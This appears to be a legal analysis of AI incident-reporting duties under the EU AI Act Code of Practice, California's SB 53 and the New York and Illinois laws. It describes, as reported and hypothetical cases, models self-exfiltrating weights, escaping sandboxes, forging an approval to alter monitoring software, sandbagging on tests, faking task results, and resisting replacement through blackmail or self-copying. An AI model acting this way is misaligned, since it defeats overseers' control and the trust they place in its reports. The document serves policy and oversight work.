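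Suppose a developer learns on 2 November 2026 that a coding agent built on its model has broken into a hospital's network, and that a patient died as a result. The developer would have 10 days to report the death alone, but it has only five to report a cybersecurity breach, so the initial report is due on 7 November. If the developer files it that day, intermediate reports are due by 5 December and 2 January 2027. If it resolves the incident on 15 January, the final report is due by 16 March.

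Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. Small and medium-sized companies may be exempt from some of the chapter's reporting commitments.

### Does the Code make self-exfiltration reportable?

The entry with the five-day deadline covers "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The chapter defines exfiltration as when an unauthorised person or the model itself accesses the model's weights or associated assets in their secure storage, or transfers them out of it. So the entry covers a thief who copies the weights and a model that copies itself to an outside server. It is the closest the European reporting rules come to naming a loss-of-control event.

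Article 3(49), however, doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. If a model copies its weights to a rented server and staff delete the copy an hour later, before anyone is injured or any infrastructure fails, the signatory has to decide how to read the Code. It may add breaches to the Act's list of serious incidents, or it may only set a deadline for breaches that also cause one of the listed harms.

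The layout of Measure 9.3 suggests that it adds the breach to the harms listed in the Act. The breach appears among the results of the model's involvement, alongside death and damaged infrastructure, and the other entries reproduce the Act's harms almost word for word. Self-exfiltration would also be an odd leading example of a breach if it were almost never reportable by itself. Under the chapter's recitals, its measures are to be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

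The opposing argument rests on the chapter's glossary, which says that the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation of a term defined in Article 3. "Serious incident" is such a term. Measure 9.2 also calls for each report to identify the resulting harm and the victim, which a signatory could hardly do for a copy that it deleted before anyone used it. The entry would still have an effect if it only set a deadline, because in the hospital example above it cuts the time for reporting a death from 10 days to five.

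The narrower interpretation is legally stronger, since a voluntary code can't amend a regulation. Some breaches will still meet the Act's definition because of their consequences. For example, a model that breaks into a company and exposes many people's personal data may infringe data-protection rules that protect fundamental rights. Stolen weights might count as serious harm to property, although the developer still has a copy and the Act doesn't settle whether digital files are property.

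A cautious signatory will probably report self-exfiltration within five days anyway. It has little to gain from arguing to the AI Office that the entry in the Code has no independent effect, and the report isn't an admission of fault. But the AI Office would have trouble fining a company under Article 55 for failing to report a case that caused no harm.

Commitment 9 sets no deadline for other kinds of loss of control, such as deception that causes neither a cybersecurity breach nor a listed harm. The glossary's definition of deception includes a model that notices a test and deliberately underperforms in it. A model that leaves its sandbox without taking its weights or attacking another system is also hard to fit into any tier.

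### Signatories and everyone else

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, among others, had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. PPC Land, a marketing-news site, reported that Meta refused to sign. Companies can join later, so the list may have changed.

Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. But the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, says in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

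Article 55 also binds providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. Until there is a European standard they can follow instead, they must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Code's five-day and 15-day limits do not bind them, but they must still report without undue delay. The Commission may well use those limits as a benchmark for what counts as undue. A non-signatory could argue that the Code is voluntary and that a complicated incident needed longer, but it would have to justify the delay case by case.

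The cybersecurity entry matters less to these companies because it binds only companies that agreed to it, whether it merely sets a deadline or widens the list of reportable events.

### Incidents before a model is released

Developers test a model most aggressively before releasing it, so it may first escape from a sandbox or attack another system during that period. Two provisions of the Act seem to exclude that period from its scope.

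Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before market release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, relies on both provisions to conclude that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

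Article 2(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This rarely helps a commercial developer, because a company testing a model it plans to sell isn't developing it solely for research.

Other parts of Chapter V imply that some duties begin earlier. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its use. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the text, shows that the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks can arise before a model reaches the compute threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* adds that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle.

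The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the start of a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run, when the model learns from vast amounts of data. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the duties that cover the whole lifecycle apply from that point through all later development. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

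The guidelines also affect what counts as a new model. PPC Land reports that they treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle, and Freshfields, a law firm, reads them the same way. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and spends the spring training a stronger version from the same pre-trained base. In May, that unreleased version escapes during a test and damages a company's equipment. On the Commission's approach, the version belongs to a model already on the market, so the exclusion for earlier testing most likely no longer applies. If the developer had started a fresh pre-training run, the escape would involve a new model that had never been on the market, so a regulator would need the broader argument that Article 55 applies throughout development.

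Internal use can also end the exclusion. In the Commission's view, a company places a model on the market when it uses the model in-house for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its European products may therefore already be covered. Running the model in a sandbox to measure its hacking skills probably doesn't count as placing it on the market.

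The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the copy on DATUREX's site. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An accidental escape from an isolated test doesn't fit this definition well, even if the model attacks a working website and the conditions are real in that sense. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September 2026 that it was unclear how the exclusion applied to such escapes, and that lawmakers and legal experts were discussing whether the Act needed an update.

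Once a developer releases a model, it might also have to report incidents that occurred during testing. Recital 25, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, preserves the duty to comply with the Act when a system reaches the market as a result of research and development. The AI Office could argue that "relevant information about serious incidents" then includes incidents from testing. By then, though, the incident might be months old, and the report of little use to anyone trying to contain the damage.

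The Commission's approach fits Chapter V as a whole better, particularly for a model that a company intends to sell in Europe. But Article 2(8) is categorical and, unlike Recital 115, binding. If the Commission fined a company over an incident in early testing, the company would have a serious defence. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (April 2025) already described doubts about the Act's relevance during development, and only the Court of Justice can settle them authoritatively.

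Signatories are less able to rely on the exclusion because they have committed to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the chapter expressly says includes development before release. A signatory that does not report a death during testing could have a defence under the Act and still break its commitment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

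### Dates and fines

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it with fines until 2 August 2026. The Commission promised that, during that first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a version released in 2026 belongs to the same lifecycle as a model released in early 2025, its provider could claim the extra time for that version too. The Commission is unlikely to welcome this argument, but it follows from the same reasoning that brings unreleased versions within the Act.

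The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Under Article 101, the Commission can impose the fine itself if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

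Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt a company more than a one-time fine. For general-purpose models, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

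## What is a critical safety incident under California's SB 53?

The enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Only the one based on deception doesn't require harm:

- access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, without authorisation and with death or bodily injury as a result
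- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Under the enacted reporting duty, property damage counts only as part of a catastrophic risk, where it must exceed $1 billion. Some summaries, including Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025), list it separately, perhaps because of earlier drafts or a second definition that the same law added to the Labor Code. That definition counts property damage after a theft of model weights, but it belongs to the whistleblower rules and doesn't determine what a company must report.

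### Access to model weights

SB 53's definition doesn't specify who must gain access to the weights, so it most likely covers a model copying itself to an outside server as well as a thief stealing the file.

Most thefts of model weights don't meet the injury requirement when a report would be most useful. If a hacker copies a model's weights in March, the developer has nothing to report under this category. The hacker might remove the safeguards and sell the model to someone who uses it in November to attack a hospital, injuring a patient. The theft may then become a critical safety incident, but the developer can't monitor the stolen copy and may never learn what happened. The law doesn't specify how close the link between the theft and the injury must be.

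SB 53 sets a lower threshold for harm to people than the AI Act does. Any bodily injury is enough, whereas the AI Act requires serious harm to a person's health.

### Loss of control

SB 53 lists loss of control as a ground for reporting but does not define it. The legislature also gives loss of control as one example of a catastrophic risk in its findings, which explain why it passed the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closer to a definition in September 2025, when it described models that cause harm while no person is directly in charge of them. A court could consult this description, but it is very broad because many AI agents already work for long periods without direct human control.

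SB 53 doesn't specify who has to lose control of the model. In a warehouse whose robots run on a frontier model, for example, a supervisor might order a robot to stop, only for it to keep moving and break a worker's hand. The better reading is that the supervisor lost control of the model, because he was responsible for the robot and couldn't stop it. The model's developer might argue that nobody lost control, because it could have cut off the warehouse's access at any time.

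It is also unclear whether a hacker taking over a model counts as a loss of control. For example, a hacker can plant instructions on a web page that an AI agent reads and obeys. The agent is then under the hacker's control instead of the developer's or user's.

The requirement of death or bodily injury is clearer, but it produces odd results. The worker's broken hand would make the warehouse incident reportable. If the same model ignored its operators and destroyed business records worth $900 million, the developer would not have to report it under this category because nobody was hurt. The damage would also be too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

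Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 doesn't mention indirect causes. If an agent shut down a hospital's network and a patient died after their ambulance had to go elsewhere, the developer could argue that the agent didn't cause the death. But the California Legislature instructed courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which weakens this argument.

### Catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. That work includes developing, storing, using and deploying the model. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause damage to property or loss of property above $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

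- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

Property can be intangible, so destroyed data may count towards the $1 billion threshold, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm that the model didn't materially contribute to, and information from a model that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

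SB 53 doesn't define "evading the control" either. The phrase suggests that the model does something to escape, such as switching off a monitoring program. "Loss of control" could also include cases where people lose control of a model through their own mistake. The words "or user" mean that a model can evade a customer's control even if its developer can still shut it down.

Evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it creates a foreseeable risk of a disaster on the required scale. For example, a model that leaves its sandbox and downloads some software has evaded control, but its developer may reasonably conclude that the episode couldn't have killed 50 people.

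The law is less clear about how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialised". Suppose a chatbot helps a terrorist make a nerve agent that kills 20 people but could have killed thousands. The terrorist was in control of the chatbot, and nobody stole its weights, so the developer has to report the attack only if it counts as harm from a catastrophic risk. On the natural reading it doesn't, because the law defines a catastrophic risk by a disaster that harms more than 50 people. But one could argue that a smaller harm counts, because the category refers only to "harm" and sets no minimum of its own. The instruction to interpret the law liberally supports this view, though a company facing a penalty could reasonably argue that the threshold applies.

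### Models in development

SB 53 has no general exclusion for research and testing like the one in Article 2(8) of the AI Act, so a developer must report an injury from an unreleased frontier model if the incident fits one of the categories. However, a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company that starts a training run intending to pass this threshold is already a frontier developer, but its model arguably isn't a frontier model yet, so an incident at that stage may not have to be reported.

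For a model built on an earlier one, the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

### How the bill narrowed

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced a wider version on 9 July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. That version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a week later, defined a critical safety incident much more broadly than the final law does.

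| Category | July 2025 draft | Enacted reporting duty | Enacted whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | No harm required | Death or bodily injury | Death, bodily injury or property damage |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from a risk to more than 100 people or $1 billion | Harm from a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion | Same as the reporting duty |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury |
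| Deception of the developer | No link to catastrophic risk required | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as the reporting duty |

Lowering the number of victims was the main change that broadened the definition. Lawmakers also narrowed the conduct that can create a catastrophic risk. The July draft included models that "assist in" a cyberattack and crimes committed with "limited human intervention". The final text requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight, so that part of the definition doesn't cover a hacker who directs a model through each step of an attack. The draft also counted damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct". The final text drops that phrase, so an agent that steals $20 million from each of 100 companies may not reach the $1 billion threshold if each theft is a separate incident.

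The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns", but it is less clear who asked for which change. San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that Wiener held discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group, and that the AI company Anthropic gave technical assistance. Wiener's office told the newspaper it was unable to say who had made individual edits.

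The whistleblower definition looks like it was left over from an intermediate draft. It also covers all foundation models, including those below the computing threshold. In practice, the definition affects which employees are protected, because the law protects those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

California does not appear to have amended the definition of a critical safety incident as of October 2026. The codified version on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, matched the enacted text in May 2026. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers by 1 January 2027, but it doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

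### Reporting an incident

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a company that knows of an injury but is still investigating its model's role could argue that the 15 days haven't started. The law also has no equivalent of the European Code's commitment to search police reports, news and social media for incidents. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, but they choose the method.

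If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. According to the committee's September analysis, these bodies can respond faster than Cal OES, and the developer must still report to Cal OES within 15 days.

The 24-hour rule fits poorly with the final definition. The committee proposed it in July 2025, when the theft of weights was reportable even if no one had been hurt. Now most incidents count as critical safety incidents only after causing harm, so the rule mainly covers deception and incidents that threaten further victims. In September the committee still gave the example of a developer discovering that its model helped make a bioweapon, but that doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories unless someone has already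 released the weapon.

The reporting form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model

SB 53 requires far less in a report than the European Code does. A developer doesn't have to explain the cause, name the victims or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. It may amend its report if it learns more, but the law doesn't require a follow-up. The developer does have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so its lawyers will probably decide whether it does before anyone files a report.

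Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs both the public and developers to the same confidential portal. Cal OES must review developers' reports but is not required to review the public's. The law also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

Even without an incident, large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Their frameworks must address the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. A near miss could therefore appear in a summary, but only if the company included it in an assessment.

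### Confidentiality and federal rules

The public can't obtain incident reports under the California Public Records Act, because the legislature believed disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security.

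From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train models this large, so Cal OES may have to leave out much of the detail to keep the companies anonymous.

Cal OES can also let developers follow federal reporting rules instead. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it needn't require reports to California. A developer that declares to Cal OES that it will use the designated document can comply with SB 53's reporting section by meeting the federal standards. If the developer then fails to meet them, it violates California law,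 even if the federal document is only guidance.

Congress could override SB 53, which doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discourages state regulation of AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the administration's position "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

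### Penalties

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Late amendments to the bill lowered the maximum from $10 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. By comparison, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models under Article 101 of the AI Act is at least €15 million.

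A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must report the same incidents, but section 22757.15 provides no penalty if it doesn't. Its employees can still report the violation to the attorney general with protection from retaliation, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million, so a small laboratory in a large group can still face the penalty.

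Large developers also face the penalty if they fail to follow their own safety frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to tell Cal OES about every sandbox escape, it could be liable for hiding one even if the escape isn't a critical safety incident.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four categories and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The governor of New York signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois law followed on 6 July. Three of its four categories require harm to have occurred, although Capitol News Illinois described the law as covering incidents that "could cause harm".

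The main differences are procedural. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, which contains the amended New York text, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the period | Discovery of the incident | Determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
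| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual public-sector report | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

All three states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. Illinois delays its rules on safety frameworks and audits until 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but does not delay its rules on incident reports.

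The two newer laws also treat federal rules differently. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer that follows a designated federal regime must send copies of its federal incident reports to New York at the same time as it files them federally. Illinois will accept a federal regime only if it also requires independent audits.

The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois gives developers less room to delay than California's discovery test. If a developer learns on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027 that its model has probably injured someone after a loss of control, it must report to New York and Illinois by the morning of Thursday 4 March. California's deadline is 16 March at the earliest, and the developer could argue that it hasn't yet "discovered" an incident. A company that operates in all three states will probably prepare its reports to meet the 72-hour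 deadline.

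## When is a model's deception of its developer reportable?

SB 53 requires a developer to report a frontier model's deception only when five conditions hold at once. In the codified text on Counsel Stack, they are that the model:

- uses "deceptive techniques"
- uses them "against the frontier developer"
- does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer
- acts "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"
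- acts "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

SB 53's deception category is the only behaviour-based trigger in the three regimes. But the law doesn't define deception, controls, monitoring or evaluation, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the law without explaining these terms. As of November 2026, no court appears to have interpreted the category.

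Suppose an AI company uses its newest model as a coding agent on its own systems. An engineer must approve any change to the software that monitors such agents. The agent changes the software without approval and enters a false approval under an engineer's name. Nobody is hurt, and the company finds the entry a week later.

### Deceptive techniques

On a narrow reading, deception requires intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a policy group's summary of the law, takes this view when it describes the category as a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards". On this reading, the company would have to show that the agent had information showing that nobody had approved the change, and that it made the entry to hide this. On a broad reading, a false record that would mislead the company is enough.

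The text somewhat favors the broad reading. It doesn't contain the word "intentionally", and a "technique" is a method rather than a state of mind. Elsewhere in SB 53, lawmakers dealt with machine intent by considering whether a model's conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it, but they included no such comparison here. That could mean intent is irrelevant, or that they thought the word "deceptive" already implied it.

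Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. But if intentions are ignored, the condition would cover ordinary mistakes, since language models often produce false statements that serve no purpose. For example, an agent may falsely record an approval because it has seen thousands of records that end with one and is completing the pattern.

A workable test is whether the falsehood helped the agent get past an obstacle. California's AI policy report similarly warned, in a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that advanced systems may develop deceptive behaviours "to achieve their objectives". To apply the test, the company could rerun the task many times, with and without the approval rule. If the agent invents approvals equally often either way, it is probably completing a pattern. If it does so only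 when the rule blocks its work, the company has good evidence of deception without having to prove anything about the agent's mental states.

Omissions are harder to classify. An agent that breaks a rule but leaves an accurate log hasn't deceived anyone, even if nobody reads the log, whereas an agent that deletes the log entry has. An intermediate case is an agent that keeps an accurate log but leaves the forbidden step out of its summary for its supervisor. A developer could call this a poor summary, while a regulator could call it a deceptive technique, especially if the agent's summaries are otherwise complete.

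### Against the developer

The false approval misled the company that trained the model, so it meets this condition. If a bank used the same model and the agent falsified an approval by the bank's staff, the agent would have deceived a customer rather than the developer.

SB 53 probably excludes the bank's case. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades the control of its "frontier developer or user", but the deception category mentions only the developer. Courts usually assume that lawmakers intended such differences. The requirement that the model deceive its developer also excludes GPT-4's lie to the worker who solved a puzzle for it, and an experiment described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in which models losing at chess sometimes hacked the opposing program to make it forfeit.

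A broader reading would include people and systems that act on the developer's behalf. Many companies use one AI model to monitor another, and a model that feeds false information to the monitor has most likely deceived the developer, even if no employee saw it. The same argument applies to a contractor that reviews logs for the developer, but it is weaker for an independent laboratory that tests the model for its own research. The developer's contract with the outside organisation, and a record of who relied on the false information, would usually settle whether the model deceived the developer.

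### Controls and monitoring

Controls plausibly include permission limits, sandboxes and approval rules. Monitoring includes logs, automated alarms and human review. The false approval subverted a control directly, and the unapproved change may also have weakened the company's monitoring.

A failed attempt at deception probably counts, because the phrase "uses deceptive techniques … to subvert" describes the techniques' purpose. The narrow reading requires the deception to work. Under that reading, if an alarm had blocked the agent's change, the company could say that its controls had worked and that the agent had subverted nothing. A company with good monitoring would then rarely have anything to report, because it would catch the deception in time.

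It is less clear whether a test score is a control. A model that cheats on a programming test deceives its developer about its skill, which on the narrow reading has nothing to do with safeguards. However, developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities and the developer then releases it with weaker safeguards, the deception has undermined a control. The developer's safety framework should show whether a decision about safeguards depended on that test.

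A model that leaves a sandbox through a software flaw has subverted a control, but the developer would still need evidence that the model disguised what it was doing.

### The evaluation exception

Developers regularly test whether a model will deceive them by setting up situations that encourage it. SB 53 exempts these tests from reporting, since a developer that had to report every deception it found might run fewer tests. The false approval happened during ordinary work, so the exemption doesn't apply.

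An evaluation built to test hacking is harder to classify. "This behavior" most naturally refers to the whole preceding phrase, the use of deception against the developer to subvert its controls. A hacking test is designed to find out whether a model can break into a target, so on this reading the test isn't exempt if the model deceives the company running it. Arnold and Llerena lean toward the same view of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began in a hacking test. However, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply to the breach.

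The developer's best counterargument is that hacking often involves deception, so researchers who reward a model for getting past simulated defenders can expect it to disguise its activity. But that shows only that they designed the test to elicit deception of the simulated defenders. If the model also falsifies the record that the researchers use to supervise the test, it has deceived the researchers too.

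A test plan written in advance would be the best evidence. It should show what the researchers wanted to elicit, which instructions they would give and what they would score. A plan written after the event, or one whose stated scope is "all undesirable behaviour", should carry much less weight.

Even with a good plan, some cases are hard to classify, such as when a model in a genuine deception test goes beyond the staged environment and alters a real company log. The words "outside of the context of" suggest that anything during the test is exempt, while the word "designed" suggests that only the staged behaviour is. Deception during training is easier to classify. It can be reportable, because a reinforcement-learning run isn't normally an evaluation.

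A model that falsifies a record during a real task has acted outside an evaluation, even if it mistook the task for a test.

### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Most disputes will probably be about this condition, since one false approval falls far short of harming more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest condition to satisfy, partly because most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the potential consequences of its actions.

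SB 53 doesn't set a baseline for judging whether risk has increased, so a company first has to choose one. The choice can change whether the deception is reportable.

| Compared with | Does the false approval show an increase? |
|---|---|
| The developer's last risk assessment of the model | Yes, if the assessment assumed that agents follow approval rules |
| The same model acting openly | Usually, because people find it harder to stop hidden actions |
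| The developer's earlier models | No, if they falsified records just as often and had similar abilities |
| Older technologies, such as search engines | Almost always, because a search engine can't falsify an approval |

The comparison with older technologies comes from the expert group, which recommended that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what society already accepts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited this advice to explain the definition of catastrophic risk. The advice helps lawmakers decide which dangers to regulate, but it is of little use for assessing a single incident.

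The last risk assessment is the most sensible baseline, because a large developer should already have one in writing. Anthropic, for example, has published a framework under SB 53 that covers sabotage and loss of control and sorts models into tiers by capability. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework and may have nothing comparable. Under this baseline, a developer that expects more deception may also have to report less of it. A company that has already written that its models sometimes falsify records could argue that the next case shows nothing new.

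The word "demonstrates" in the statute also matters, because an incident can demonstrate a risk without adding to it. If the company catches the agent at once and shuts it down, the false approval hasn't made anyone less safe, but it may still show that the company had underestimated the danger. The statutory wording covers this case. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary, shortens the condition to deception "that increases catastrophic risks", which arguably doesn't cover it.

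SB 53 also doesn't specify how large an increase must be to count as "material". Suppose a developer raises its estimate of the annual chance of a catastrophe involving its model from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The estimated risk has doubled, but it has risen by only 0.001 percentage points, and few developers could defend estimates that precise.

The law's history supports a position between the extremes. The July 2025 draft didn't contain this condition, so the added words must exclude some cases. But lawmakers added an injury requirement to other categories and left it out of this one, so a company shouldn't wait to report deception until it nearly causes a disaster. The law's purpose also favours a lower threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, says the law aims to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy.

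Whether the company should report the coding agent's falsified approval depends on what the agent changed and what else it could reach. The company should report it if the agent switched off the monitoring of every agent in the company, including agents capable of serious cyberattacks. It could reasonably decide not to if the agent only corrected a spelling mistake in a help page.

### The developer's evidence

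Activity logs are usually the best evidence of what an agent did. They can show that it changed a file at 14:02 and entered an engineer's approval at 14:03, while that engineer was on leave. But they contain only what the company chose to record, and an agent that can write to a log may be able to falsify it, so the company needs a separate record that the agent can't access.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the July breach, OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. In its November 2026 lawsuit, California alleges that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly. That number doesn't show how many agents deceived the company, and OpenAI may not know either if its monitoring was poor.

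In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. The proposal, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, concerns conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That description doesn't cover a false approval inside the developer's own systems.

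Many models also write out their reasoning as they work through a task before acting. If the agent wrote that a reviewer would object unless it added an approval, the company would have strong evidence of deception. The lack of such a passage would be much weaker evidence of honesty, because the written reasoning isn't a complete record of how the model reached its decision. Training a model not to write suspicious reasoning may also remove such passages without making its behaviour more honest.

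Engineers can also ask the model why it made the entry. A new copy of the model has no memory of the episode, and if they show it the logs, it is interpreting the same evidence they have. Its answer may also be false. The answer is most useful when it includes something the engineers can check, such as the location of another altered file.

Rerunning the task can fill some of these gaps. The reruns may be exempt from reporting as evaluations designed to elicit deception, but that doesn't exempt the original episode.

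All this can take weeks. The 15-day period starts when a company "discovers" an incident, and a company could claim that it hasn't done so until it has settled all five conditions. In a proposal aimed mainly at the federal government, Anthropic (2026) keeps these conditions but would start the 15 days once a developer has facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York and Illinois will apply a similar test from January 2027. Under such a test, the company with the false approval would have to start counting well before its engineers agreed on the cause.

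### Published episodes

The system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes one of the best-known cases. Researchers told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the model indicated that it would blackmail him. Blackmail is an open threat and doesn't by itself deceive anyone. It also happened in an experiment that the researchers had staged.

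The model that copied its code onto its successor's computer was also part of an experiment. If the model hid the copy from the people in charge, it used deception to get around their control. This would still be exempt if the experiment was designed to see whether a model would secretly resist replacement. If the same model had done this during a real upgrade, and the copy showed a greater risk of catastrophe, its developer would have had a strong case for reporting it.

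METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, described a case closer to ordinary work, which Arnold and Llerena recount. METR asked a model to update a web app, and the model instead took a screenshot of a fake version. METR also reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The screenshot was false evidence, and the exception probably doesn't apply if the task was meant to measure ability. But SB 53 most likely wouldn't have required a report, because the model deceived an outside evaluator about unfinished work rather than its developer, and a fake web app demonstrates little about mass harm.

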